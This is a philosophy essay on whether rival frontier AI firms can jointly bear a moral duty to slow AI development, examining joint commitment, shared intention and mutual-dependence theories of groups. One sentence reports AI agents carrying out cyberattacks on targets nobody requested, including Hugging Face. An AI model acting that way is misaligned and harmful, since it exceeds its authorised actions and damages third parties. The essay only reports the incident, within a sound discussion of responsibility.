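# Whether a Few Frontier AI Firms Can Share a Moral Duty Without Shared Intentions

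## The firms, the question and the terms of the dispute

A frontier AI firm trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a handful exist, and they compete hard for customers and investors. During 2026 many people who work at these firms, including several who run them, argued publicly that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to be sure of controlling it, and that no single firm could do much about the pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The chief executive of Anthropic signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November the heads of OpenAI gave a similar reason for wanting shared rules, saying that cautious labs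 fall behind without them.

Suppose the firms are right about the danger, and somebody therefore ought to slow the work down. Each firm can say that if it held back, it would lose money and position while the danger stayed roughly the same, because the others would carry on. If this excuse is valid for one firm, it is valid for all of them, and then no firm does wrong even if together they cause a disaster they foresaw. One way to resist that conclusion is to say that the firms have the duty together, although none of them has it alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes sense for competitors who, for most of their history, neither pursued a common goal nor thought of themselves as one group.

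The excuse applies only to the pace of the frontier as a whole. The leading firms could in theory slow their own work at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, and two of them have done so for short periods. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost" in its leaders' words. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. But a firm cannot slow its rivals by slowing itself, and the danger is supposed to depend on the pace of the whole frontier.

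As early as 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an OpenAI paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, described careful development as a collective action problem between companies. They believed that many companies would prefer to build AI at a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but that competition rewards each of them for hurrying. They thought cooperation was more likely where developers trust one another, where everyone gains a lot from mutual restraint and loses a lot from mutual recklessness, and where a firm risks little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. This analysis of incentives explains why restraint is hard and what might make it easier, but it leaves open whether the firms would together be doing wrong if they never managed it.

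Governments could obviously bear the duty instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that only law can ensure that every firm complies. But a legislature's duty to act would not cancel whatever duty the firms have in the meantime. Writing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether anyone should let the AI industry police itself. That question concerns authority, and a firm can have a duty to restrain itself without having any right to be the only judge of whether it has done so.

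### Which firms

As of September 2026, the frontier AI firms usually listed are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted these as the four biggest AI labs. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet has the final say there.

The list has no clear boundary. Senior scientists at Meta and at Thinking Machines, a smaller company, signed the July statement, and VandeHei and Allen group Microsoft's head of AI with the leaders of the larger labs. Chinese developers are usually left out, which matters more. In the September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects would overtake them if they slowed further. A claim about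 what "the firms" could achieve together may therefore be true only if the list includes more than the four.

### Why a single firm can have duties

Most people are comfortable saying that a company should have behaved better. The philosopher Christian List defends this idea in *Group Responsibility* (2019). He begins with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. If only human beings can be responsible, and each of them did only a little wrong, some of the responsibility for the deaths seems to belong to nobody.

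List does not infer from this that the company was responsible. Unfortunately, there may sometimes be less blame to assign than the harm seems to call for, as after a freak stampede in which no pedestrian did anything wrong. Similarly, the fact that it would be dreadful if nobody had a duty to slow down does not prove that the AI firms have one together.

List instead offers a test of agency that does not mention groups. An intentional agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on the world to pursue those goals in light of its representations. List thinks companies pass because economists cannot explain what companies do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and we normally take a property to be real when our best explanations need it. A group that passes is a group agent, with its own procedure for forming goals and making decisions.

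The procedure matters because its results can differ from what any member thinks. List's example is a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if and only if the defendant did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so every judge thinks the defendant is not liable. But each point has a majority of two to one. If the court votes on the points and then draws the conclusion, it finds the defendant liable, a verdict no judge shares.

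Agency alone is not enough for blame, since a cat is an agent too. List adds that a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments about its options and be guided by them, must have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and must have control over its choice. These conditions for responsibility also apply to duties, because a duty is useful only to something that can recognise it and act on it. A frontier AI firm seems to meet them. It knows more about its own models than any outsider. As for moral judgment, Amodei thinks that AI can be built safely, and wrote of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Even someone who doubts this treats Anthropic as something that could keep or break its word. Control is the most contestable condition, given how much the firms say about competitive pressure,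 but the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are decent evidence that they could have moved more slowly.

In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (Ludwig 2019), Kirk Ludwig denies that there are any group agents, including companies and courts. On his account, a US Supreme Court ruling consists only of each justice's contribution, made by voting in a certain role. Someone who agrees with Ludwig can still ask whether there is a shared duty to slow down, but only among the executives, directors and staff of the four companies. Treating the firms as agents is the more common starting point, and it fits the way the law treats them.

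### Why the set of firms is different

The four firms have no common board, court or similar body above them. On 12 September 2026 their leaders endorsed a slower pace one after another, within nine hours. They agreed in that each said much the same thing, but they did not decide anything as a body, because there was no procedure whose result would have counted as the decision of all four. OpenAI's November proposal did not fill this gap. As Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit on capability should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two also valued competition because it drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power, so they were hardly proposing to merge the firms into one decision-maker.

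If the four firms are not a group agent, they might be an aggregate or a non-agentive group. An aggregate is a set whose members merely share a property. Companies whose names begin with A form an aggregate, and nobody would expect them to have a joint duty. A non-agentive group consists of agents who stand in some more significant relation to one another, although the group is not itself an agent. For example, List holds that two people carrying a sofa downstairs act jointly but do not form a third agent.

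Usage varies in the literature. Peter French, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* summarises, uses "aggregate" for mobs, passing crowds and people with a common characteristic. He contrasts these with "conglomerates", which have decision procedures. Larry May added an intermediate category, the "putative group", which has enough leadership and solidarity to set up such a procedure but has not yet done so. May's category fits the AI firms better than either of French's, if rivals who publicly want the same thing can count as having solidarity.

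A well-known case from Virginia Held shows why the middle category matters. Three pedestrians come upon a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding badly from the leg. They cannot agree on what to do first, or even on how to organise themselves, so they do nothing. Held concluded that the three were responsible for failing to form a group that could decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this verdict puzzling, arguing that any blame falls on the three separately and none remains for the collection.

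Held's pedestrians are people, as are the members of most groups in this literature, but here the members are companies. Companies have staff, lawyers and years in which to talk, where the pedestrians had minutes, so a failure to organise looks less excusable. But the firms might lose a great deal by cooperating, unlike the pedestrians, and Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between them are "legally challenging" without government support. Companies also pose a difficulty for theories that explain groups by what their members intend or how they think of themselves. A person can think "we are doing this together". Anyone applying such a theory to the firms must first settle whether a company can think this, and whose thoughts would count as the company's.

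### "They ought to slow down"

The sentence "the firms ought to slow down" has two meanings. Ludwig illustrates the ambiguity with "we lifted a bench", which can mean that each of us lifted a bench (the distributive reading) or that we all contributed to lifting one bench (the collective reading). Sentences with "ought" are ambiguous in the same way. If a bench is too heavy for one person, it may be that two bystanders ought to lift it off a child together, even though neither ought to lift it alone, since neither can.

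Amodei's September plan contains a clear example of each reading. Its first step is for every frontier firm to give outside evaluators employee-like access. A firm can do that whatever the others do, and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, so "they ought to admit evaluators" is most naturally read as a claim about each firm. In the second step, firms in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. One firm cannot do that by itself, so "they ought to coordinate" is most naturally read as a claim about all the firms together.

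A collective duty is a moral duty that several agents have together and that is not just the sum of their separate duties. The collective reading of "they ought" is the natural way to express such a duty, but it does not prove that one exists. On Ludwig's account of the bench, several agents contribute to one event and "we" names no further agent. Ludwig also holds that any claim about a group's moral responsibility must reduce entirely to claims about its members' responsibilities. Someone could extend this view to duties and say that the firms' joint duty is a convenient label for what each firm owes given what the others are likely to do.

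Philosophers also tend to distinguish duty, which concerns what someone must do in the future, from responsibility, which concerns who must answer for harm that someone did or failed to prevent. In ordinary English "responsibility" covers both, which causes a good deal of confusion. A firm can have a duty without being responsible for past harm. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had to answer for the attacks, but Amodei wrote that every frontier firm must act as if the incident had happened to it. He was asserting a duty for companies that had no part in the harm. The catastrophe that the firms warn of has not occurred, so the question about slowing down is primarily one of duty.

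### The argument

The case for a shared duty has four steps:

1. The firms are a group of a certain kind.
2. Groups of that kind can have duties.
3. The conditions for a duty to limit the danger hold.
4. So the firms together have a duty to limit the danger.

The argument depends mainly on the phrase "of a certain kind", which must mean the same thing in the first two premises, though its meaning can easily shift. If a group is any set of companies in the same line of business, premise 1 is obviously true, but premise 2 then grants duties to sets that seem no better suited to bearing them than the one in the hair-colour case. If a group must have a decision procedure, premise 2 is easy to accept, but premise 1 is false of the firms as they now stand. A defender needs a definition of a group that is strict enough for the groups it covers to bear duties and loose enough to include competitors.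 Premise 3 raises separate questions, chiefly whether the danger is grave enough, whether these firms could reduce it by acting together, and whether the burden on them would be reasonable.

Margaret Gilbert's theory bears on premise 1 because it holds that people form a group when they jointly commit to doing something as a body, and the firms may never have done that. Elizabeth Cripps's work also bears on premise 1, since on her account mutual dependence can make people a group even if they do not acknowledge being one. Stephanie Collins objects to premise 2 because she holds that only agents can have duties, so a group that is not an agent has none.

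## Plural subjects and joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert builds her theory of groups from very small cases. In *Walking Together* (1990), which introduces the main ideas of her book *On Social Facts* (1989), she asked what we would have to add to a solitary walk to make it a walk that two people take together. She thought the answer would also hold for families, guilds and armies. If she is right, it should tell us whether four competing companies are a group.

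### Jack and Sue

Gilbert imagines Sue Jones out walking alone when a man in a black cloak starts walking about a foot away from her. They are not walking together, which may be what bothers her. Now suppose she recognises him as Jack Smith, and they would like to get to know each other. Each now has the goal of walking beside the other. But Sue looks worried and Jack has a reputation as a recluse, so each may think the other wants to be left alone. Gilbert concludes that two people can have matching goals without doing anything together.

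Gilbert thinks Jack and Sue's goals are still not enough for them to be walking together, even if the goals are common knowledge, meaning roughly that they are completely out in the open between them. She considers what happens when Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead. If the two are on a walk together, Sue can call out "Jack!" with some impatience, or tell him to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to do so. If they merely know that each wants the other's company, Jack is being imprudent, since he is about to lose something he wants, and perhaps inconsiderate, but nothing has happened between them that gives Sue the standing to tell him off. Gilbert thinks this is true even if they announce their goals to each other and say they will do what they can to achieve them, because the announcements only give Sue better evidence about what Jack will do.

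An ordinary exchange is enough to make Jack and Sue's walk a shared one. Jack coughs and asks whether Sue would mind if he joined her, and she replies that she would like some company. On Gilbert's analysis, each has openly expressed readiness to commit with the other to the goal of walking in one another's company, and this is common knowledge between them. Nothing more is needed for a joint commitment, and the people who have one are a plural subject. Gilbert first wrote of joint commitment in *On Social Facts* and relied on the idea more heavily afterwards. By the time of *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* (2011), she somewhat regretted the phrase "plural subject", because it had led some readers to suspect her of believing in a "spooky" extra being.

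According to a review of Gilbert's 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people can express readiness for a joint commitment through actions as well as words, provided that the background makes the actions intelligible as expressions of readiness. They need not enter the commitment deliberately. Gilbert thinks a joint commitment can grow slowly among people who never meet, and can form even when somebody agrees only under heavy pressure. So neither the lack of a signed agreement nor the pressure of competition would prove that the AI firms have no joint commitment.

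The parties also become committed at the same moment. Gilbert contrasts this with an exchange of promises, in which each person binds himself separately, and with an offer such as "I will commit once you have", which requires somebody to go first. Each party to a joint commitment expresses a readiness that takes effect only when everyone else has done the same. A firm that expressed this kind of readiness would therefore not be bound to slow down while its competitors were still free to race, though it could lose out if they later broke the commitment. *Gilbert on social facts* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, objects that Gilbert makes collective action too easy, given how much attention other theorists pay to free-riding. The objection is fair against a theory meant to predict whether groups will succeed, but Gilbert's main claim is about what the parties owe one another,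 and people can owe something even when they are strongly tempted not to deliver it.

### What the commitment requires

Every joint commitment is a commitment to do something "as a body". In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Gilbert explains that people who endorse a goal as a body must, through their separate actions, imitate a single person with that goal as well as they can. If we are painting a room and you have just finished one wall, I should not paint it again. The parties need not personally want the goal. Marta and José, for example, are walking to the bank together, but neither wants to get there, so Marta plans to pick a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert thinks that getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

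If José stops walking, Marta has the standing to demand that he carry on and to rebuke him for stopping. Gilbert treats this as equivalent to saying that José owes it to Marta to keep walking. She explains that the two of them jointly determined what each ought to do, other things being equal, so each can hold the other to the arrangement as its co-author. A bystander who watches José stop lacks this standing.

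These obligations are not moral ones, or at least do not depend on the goal being morally acceptable. In Gilbert's example, Jim and Jack agree to set a fire in a dry valley. If Jim loses his nerve, Jack is in a position to insist that he go through with it, even though Jim should not.

Finally, no party can end the commitment alone. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert allows exceptions when the parties have a special understanding, for instance that either may drop out at will. She also distinguishes breaking a commitment from ending it. José may be morally right to leave without Marta's agreement, but until she agrees, he is failing to do something he owes her.

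### Leaving without permission

This last rule has attracted the most doubt. Gilbert and Michael Bratman, one of her main opponents, each relied confidently on intuitions about an example. Bratman imagined two people who meet on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and walk along chatting until one of them leaves at 59th. He found it strained to insist that either needed the other's permission to leave. In Gilbert's example, Heinrich claps his hand to his brow, cries "Oh No!" and hurries away from Andrea, who will understand that he has made some kind of mistake.

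In the first study of *Normativity in joint action*, Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar gave each of 153 American adults one of three stories about Will, whose car has broken down, and Alexander, a passer-by. Alexander walks past, helps to push for a few seconds, or says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In both helping stories, he then leaves without a word. Participants rated his obligation to tell Will he was leaving on a scale from 0 to 6. The median rating was 0 if he had never helped, 4 if he had helped briefly and 3.5 if he had helped for longer. Ratings of whether he had any obligation to help in the first place did not differ significantly between the stories. This suggests that starting to push created a new obligation, much as Gilbert would expect.

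But an obligation to give notice is weaker than one to obtain permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, tested the stronger claim on 214 American adults, using versions of Bratman's Fifth Avenue walk. Each participant read one version and rated, again from 0 to 6, how far the two walkers were acting together and whether the one who left had to seek permission.

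| Version of the walk | Acting together (median) | Has to seek permission (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that they are walking together | 1 | 0 |
| Minimal signs of a walk together | 2.5 | 0 |
| They walk, chat and laugh together | 4 | 1 |
| They promise to walk together | 4 | 3 |

In the last two rows, people who read about the promise and people who read about the chatting and laughing gave the same median rating for togetherness, but very different ones for permission. Permission ratings were significantly higher in the promise version than in the first two versions, and the difference from the third narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Gomez-Lavin and Rachar concluded that the need for permission comes from promising, and that people who merely act together do not need it.

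The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a median of 2.5 means that many participants were unsure whether the two were acting together. A follow-up with 192 people showed that question order was the reason. In the minimal version, the median rating for togetherness was 2 when participants had to answer the permission question first and 4 in every other order. The median for an obligation to notify was 5 in every order, compared with 1 for permission. So even people who thought the walkers were fairly clearly together mostly saw no need for permission.

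The philosopher Guido Löhr objected, among other things, that the permission question used "have to" while the notification question used the milder "should". In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) therefore asked 101 new participants whether the person leaving *should* seek permission. The median ratings were 0.15 for the minimal walk and 4 for the promise, and neither set of ratings differed significantly from those under the "have to" wording.

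Gilbert has a reply in her 2022 paper, which discusses a nearly identical encounter between Patty and Fred on Fifth Avenue and describes them as walking together "as long as that suits them both". If that is their understanding, Patty needs no further permission because Fred has in effect already given it. This is plausible for strangers or acquaintances who bump into each other. But if a defender of the rule finds such an understanding whenever people think that somebody may leave, no experiment could count against the rule. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reverse the default, so that people may leave once they have given notice unless they are bound by a promise or something similar. They also admit that telling somebody you are leaving differs little from implicitly asking to leave.

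On balance, the results count against Gilbert's rule on withdrawal as a general truth about acting together, but they support her broader view that people who act together owe each other something. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, found that people see such obligations even when the joint action is immoral, which fits Gilbert's example of the arsonists. The participants in these studies were not judging companies, and leaving a stroll early does the other person very little harm. Still, if the findings carry over to companies, a firm that joined a common effort without promising anything could leave by giving notice.

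### Searle, Bratman and Kutz

Other philosophers also think that acting together requires a special state of mind, but not a joint commitment. In John Searle's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes, people in a park run to the same shelter when it suddenly starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece could make exactly the same movements. For Searle, the difference is that each dancer's intention to run derives from an intention of the form "we are doing this". He thinks this we-intention is a basic attitude that cannot be built out of ordinary intentions about what "I" will do. Each person has it individually, and somebody could have it while hallucinating a partner, although then there would be nobody to share it with.

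Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary intentions. If you and I share an intention to paint a house, each of us intends that we paint it and that our more detailed plans fit together. If I am determined to paint it green all over and you purple, we do not share the intention. Each of us must also intend to act because of, and in line with, both our own intentions and the other's. Bratman accepts that people who act together very often have moral obligations to one another, but he denies that they must have them.

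Christopher Kutz's account is less demanding. He thinks people act together when they act on participatory intentions, meaning that each intends to do his or her part in a collective act and they have roughly the same act in mind. Gilbert objects that personal intentions, however well matched, leave people too "loose and separate" to be a group, and she makes the same objection to Bratman and Searle. Her opponents can answer that she has built the obligations into her definition. *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment* (Kopec and Miller 2018) offers counterexamples to her view as a whole.

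Searle has a good example of how people can each intend to do their part without acting together. The members of a business school's graduating class have all absorbed Adam Smith's idea of the invisible hand. Each sets out to pursue selfish interests, intending to do his or her part in helping humanity this way. Searle directed the example at an earlier account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, but anyone who relies on the notion of a "part" has to explain why the graduates are not acting together.

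### Rivals who have not spoken to each other

Suppose the four frontier AI firms have said nothing to one another about slowing down. Each trains the best models it can and watches what the others release. Whether their public statements between 2024 and 2026 created a joint commitment is a separate question.

Gilbert writes about human beings, so her theory has to be extended to cover firms, but she supplies most of the extension herself. In her account, the members of a group can jointly commit to letting one person make decisions for them, and that person can then commit them all to new goals, even without their knowledge. If a chief executive has this authority, the executive's expression of readiness could reasonably count as the firm's. Gilbert's theory is the easiest of the four to apply to companies because it depends less on private thoughts than the others do.

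The silent rivals still fail her first condition. Every firm may prefer a slower pace if the others slow down too, and this may even be common knowledge in the industry, but that would put them in the position of Jack and Sue before anybody coughed. Their conduct does not express readiness either. If every firm tests its models before releasing them, each has its own reasons, such as keeping its customers and avoiding lawsuits, so a rival has no reason to read the tests as an offer to act as a body.

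The rest of the account therefore does not apply to these firms. When one firm draws ahead, the others can call it reckless, as anyone can, but they cannot demand that it slow down as something it owes them. Any firm can change its safety policy without asking the others. Gilbert did not see such cases as a problem. She accepted that economic classes, such as a country's blue-collar workers, are not always plural subjects, and did not think a theory of social groups had to include them all.

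On Searle's account, the firms lack a we-intention. They are like the people in his park example, who run in the same direction because each wants to reach the shelter. An executive at one firm might privately think "we in the industry are steering this technology to safety", and Searle would allow that this is a we-intention. But if nobody at the other firms has a similar thought, the intention is not shared.

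The firms do not meet Bratman's conditions for shared intention, even though each constantly adjusts its plans to what it expects the others to do. Each makes these adjustments to beat the others. If each plans to have the most capable model at the same date, the plans cannot all succeed, and no firm intends that they should. More fundamentally, no firm intends that "we" do anything. Rivalry alone would not rule out a shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from opposing parties who pass a law together, although each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Competing firms could also slow down together for incompatible reasons, if they intended to do it together.

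Kutz's condition is probably the easiest to satisfy, because a firm could hold back and see this as its part in a common effort. But if the other firms have no such effort in mind, the firm has misunderstood its situation. A firm that competes hard because it thinks this helps humanity isn't acting jointly either, since it resembles one of Searle's business graduates. So the silent rivals are not acting together on any of the four accounts.

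### Collective blame

Gilbert's account of blame shows what the firms would be answerable for if they were a plural subject. She developed it in several papers, including "Who's to Blame?" (2006), and the 2011 paper reviews it. Her working assumption is that we are to blame if we did something horrible, nobody forced us, and we knew or should have known that it was horrible. She explains each of these conditions in terms of joint commitments. We did it if we were jointly committed to a goal and enough of us acted on that commitment to achieve it. We believed it was horrible if we were jointly committed to believing so as a body, even if none of us believed it personally.

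When a group is to blame for something, an individual member may or may not be personally to blame. Suppose Jack and Jim set a fire together. Jack may have agreed only because he knew that Jim would otherwise attack and probably kill him, and Jim may have been acting under a threat from somebody else. In that case, perhaps neither is personally culpable. In a larger group, some members may have voted against the leader who chose the terrible goal, or may not have known about the goal. Gilbert thinks that a blameless member can still reasonably feel what she calls membership guilt, a painful response to what "we" have done that does not imply any personal fault.

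Gilbert's account should appeal to anyone troubled by the firms' excuse that competition leaves each of them little choice. She shows how a group could be to blame even if every member's excuse were valid, but her argument covers only people who acted together under a joint commitment. If rival firms caused a disaster without communicating, "we did it" would be true only in the sense that each firm contributed, and Gilbert's argument requires that they acted as a jointly committed group.

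Philosophers dispute whether she requires too much here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* identifies intention as a main point of controversy over whether groups must meet the same conditions for responsibility as individuals. Some philosophers think people can do something jointly without intending it under any description, as when many polluters together cause severe environmental damage. If they are right, firms that never made a joint commitment might still jointly cause a catastrophe.

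### The missing premise

Even if the silent rivals are not a plural subject, and Gilbert is right that only plural subjects are social groups, it does not follow that the rivals have no collective duty to limit the danger. Cripps, who appeals to mutual dependence, would reject Gilbert's claim about groups.

Gilbert's theory of groups is an analysis of the concept we use when we list families, guilds and tribes together. She wrote that she ultimately did not want to argue about a label. It would be odd if being on that list determined who has moral duties. In the case of the child under the bench, the two bystanders are not a plural subject until they have communicated in some way. Yet they seem to have the duty already, which would explain why they ought to start talking.

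Her theory of obligation does not close the gap either. She describes one way people come to owe things to each other, and does not claim that it is the only way they can acquire duties. The obligations she describes are also the wrong kind. If the four firms had jointly committed to building more powerful AI as fast as possible, each would owe it to the others to hurry. A duty to limit the danger would be a moral duty, owed most obviously to people outside the firms.

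Gilbert's argument does not support the claim that only plural subjects can have moral duties together, so someone who wants to deny the firms a collective duty needs a further premise. Philosophers who deny such duties usually rely on the premise that only a moral agent can have moral duties. De Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, calls this the Moral Agency Principle and accepts it as a foundation of ethics. Stephanie Collins also accepts it. De Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold something to moral requirements if it could not understand them or could not control what it did in light of them. Gunnar Björnsson, Felix Pinkert, Anne Schwenkenbecher and Bill Wringe disagree, and defend collective duties for at least some groups that are not moral agents.

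The premise excludes the silent rivals, who have no procedure for deciding anything, but it also excludes many of Gilbert's plural subjects. De Haan argues that two friends on a walk, or a riot mob, cannot bear a duty as a group even if we grant that they are a single agent. A morally competent agent must be able to revise its goals when it learns something new, without any other agent having the power to block the revision at will. De Haan imagines a man called John, whose brain contains a device that lets a neuroscientist veto any change of intention. John notices that his boat is leaking oil but cannot stop intending to go out in it. De Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold John to moral duties, even on days when the neuroscientist chooses not to interfere. A plural subject is in a similar position under Gilbert's rule on withdrawal, since the group can drop its goal only if every member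 agrees, and so any one member can block the change.

So the claim that the firms are not a plural subject adds very little to the case against a collective duty. It does not show that they lack such a duty without the Moral Agency Principle, and under that principle the obstacle is that they have no shared way of making decisions. A joint commitment would help only if it gave them one. Even de Haan does not think the lack of a collective duty would excuse the individual firms. He holds that when we correctly say an unorganised group ought to do something, we are describing a set of individual duties, each conditional on the others.

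## Groups defined by mutual dependence

Cripps argued in *Collectivities without Intention* (2011) that people can be a group without intending anything together, and even without knowing that they are one. She came to the subject through climate change, and her doctoral thesis, *Individuals, society and the world*, defended a collective duty to set up a global institution to deal with it. She wanted a theory that would count the people whose emissions add up to climate change as a group. Most of them have never thought of one another as "us", so they are not a group under Gilbert's theory.

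### The definition

Cripps defines a set of individuals as a collectivity "if and only if those individuals are mutually dependent" for achieving or satisfying "some common or shared purpose, goal or fundamental interest", whether or not they acknowledge this. The collectivity includes everyone who is mutually dependent in this way and nobody else, since it would be arbitrary to include the whole London Symphony Orchestra except for one flautist.

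People can meet the definition in three ways. They may openly share a goal, like friends who set out to climb Monte Rosa together and want everyone to reach the summit. They may have separate, selfish goals that each can achieve only if the others cooperate. Cripps imagines strangers washed up on a remote island who care nothing for each other but have to cooperate to survive. Or they may need each other's cooperation to satisfy a fundamental interest, such as health, even if some of them don't have this as a goal.

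Cripps calls the strangers' goals "common" because no stranger can achieve theirs without the others, so nobody has to want anything for the group. This reverses the usual explanation, in which people depend on each other because they have a common goal.

Cripps counts people with blond hair as only an aggregate, because they do not depend on each other. Blind people in the UK might be a collectivity, because the provisions each needs to live as full a life as possible can be achieved only for all of them. A shared legal status isn't enough to make a group a collectivity. Many people around the world are entitled to a Spanish passport through a parent who emigrated, but have never lived in Spain and feel no tie to it, and Cripps counts them as an aggregate too.

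### Family members who intend nothing

Cripps's case against intentionalism starts with the family, which intentionalists themselves treat as a clear example of a group. A baby is a member of its family, but it doesn't know the family exists and cannot intend anything jointly with its parents. An intentionalist could reply that members need only become aware of the group eventually. This would count the baby as a member, but not a relative with a mental disability so severe that they will never be aware of the family. The intentionalist could then require awareness only from people capable of it.

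That still leaves out the teenage rebel, who is able to see himself as part of the family but denies that he is. In one version of the example, he wants a comfortable, secure life and has one in his parents' house, but won't admit that he relies on them. In another, he says he doesn't need comfort or security and dismisses them as bourgeois. His parents still think he is part of the family, and they seem to be right, given how closely their lives are tied to his.

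By this point the intentionalist defines a group as people who regard themselves as a group, plus some who can't and some who could but don't. Cripps objects that this does not tell us which people to add. She thinks we can identify them only by looking at how their lives depend on one another.

### Entry rules and the fan club

Gilbert had seen the problem with infants and suggested two solutions, both of which Cripps rejects. The first is that the existing members of a plural subject can make entry rules that decide who else is a member, so a tribe could have a rule that includes its infants. The second, which Gilbert suggested later for political societies, is that the core members can stipulate that certain others, such as their children, should be regarded as members. These others have only "imputed membership" until they take part in the joint commitment themselves.

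Cripps objects that nothing seems to limit this power. Suppose two of her young cousins, who are besotted with the *Twilight* character Edward Cullen, start a fan club and make a rule that all their first cousins are members. Cripps and her sister would then belong to a club they may never have heard of and have no wish to join. If the cousins can only impute membership, Cripps and her sister are not full members, but the club may still treat them as members for practical purposes.

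Gilbert could let core members impute membership only to people who are incapable of joining for themselves. This would protect Cripps and her sister, but not her baby nephew, and it would exclude the teenage rebel again. Gilbert could also say that parents may impute membership to their baby because the baby will probably commit to the family later, whereas nobody expects the nephew to commit to the fan club. Cripps replies that the core members might be deluded about what to expect. Telling a reasonable expectation from a delusion requires some fact that does not depend on what they want or believe. Biological relationship would leave out adoptive families, so the obvious candidate is mutual dependence. As a historical example of unlimited authority over membership, Cripps notes that after the Counter-Reformation, Catholics in Italy baptised some Jewish children secretly or by force, and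 separated them from parents who would not convert.

Cripps also accuses Gilbert of circularity. Gilbert wants to explain social groups by starting from the thoughts of individuals. But an entry rule makes somebody a member because an existing group recognises that person as one, so an explanation that relies on entry rules assumes part of what it was meant to explain.

### How a defender of Gilbert can answer

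The circularity objection is the easiest to answer. A plural subject can form without entry rules, and its members can then jointly commit to accepting a rule that adds other people. Similarly, a country might define its citizens as its founders and the children of citizens. The word "citizen" appears in its own definition, but we can still work out who is a citizen by starting with the founders.

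Other philosophers have found circularity earlier, in the formation of the plural subject itself. Sheehy (2006), in *The Reality of Social Groups*, asks what it could mean to commit to something "as a body" if not to commit to it as a group. In *Against Atomic Individualism in Plural Subject Theory*, Williams argues that people can make their readiness clear to each other only if they already share concepts, which they get from living in a society. On Gilbert's theory, that society would have to be a plural subject too. Gilbert replies that humans may have the concept of a plural subject innately. If this answer fails, her theory cannot explain how the first groups formed, but it could still be right about people who already live in societies. Sheehy suggests treating her theory as an account of one kind of group.

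A defender could also accept that membership comes in degrees. An anonymous reviewer of Cripps's paper thought this would capture something important about groups, and a baby does seem to belong to a family in a different way from its mother. Cripps replies that she can describe the difference without making anyone a second-class member. On her account, the disabled relative is a full member of the family but is not in the active subset that consciously pursues its ends. She finds it repugnant that others should decide whether such a person is a member. She admits that not everyone shares this reaction, and does not rest her argument on it.

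Another response is to argue that infants can make joint commitments, as Kane (2017) does in *Are children capable of collective intentionality?*. Kane combines Gilbert's theory with the philosopher Carol Gould's broad notion of agency, on which even small babies are agents. Kane relies on research by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who tested how readily children aged 14 to 18 months would help an adult. He found that children are helpful and cooperative in many situations from around their first birthday, and that they do not learn this from adults. But a child can help someone without making a joint commitment, which has to be common knowledge between the parties. The children in these experiments were also much older than newborns, who are already members of their families.

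Gilbert's theory handles the rebel better, because under it no party can end a joint commitment alone. If he took part in family life at nine, he does not free himself by announcing at fifteen that he has left, which would explain why his parents still feel entitled to make demands on him. But Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's experiments count against this rule. The rule also does not account for people who never took part, such as the Basque separatists Cripps mentions, who do not regard themselves as part of Spain.

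On balance, Cripps is right that some members of a family belong to it because of facts other than what anyone thinks or intends. But her examples do not refute every form of intentionalism, because in each of them several people regard the family as a group. An intentionalist could say that every group needs a core of such people, and that mutual dependence determines who else is in it. To rule this out, Cripps needs examples of groups that nobody thinks of as groups.

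### Fundamental interests

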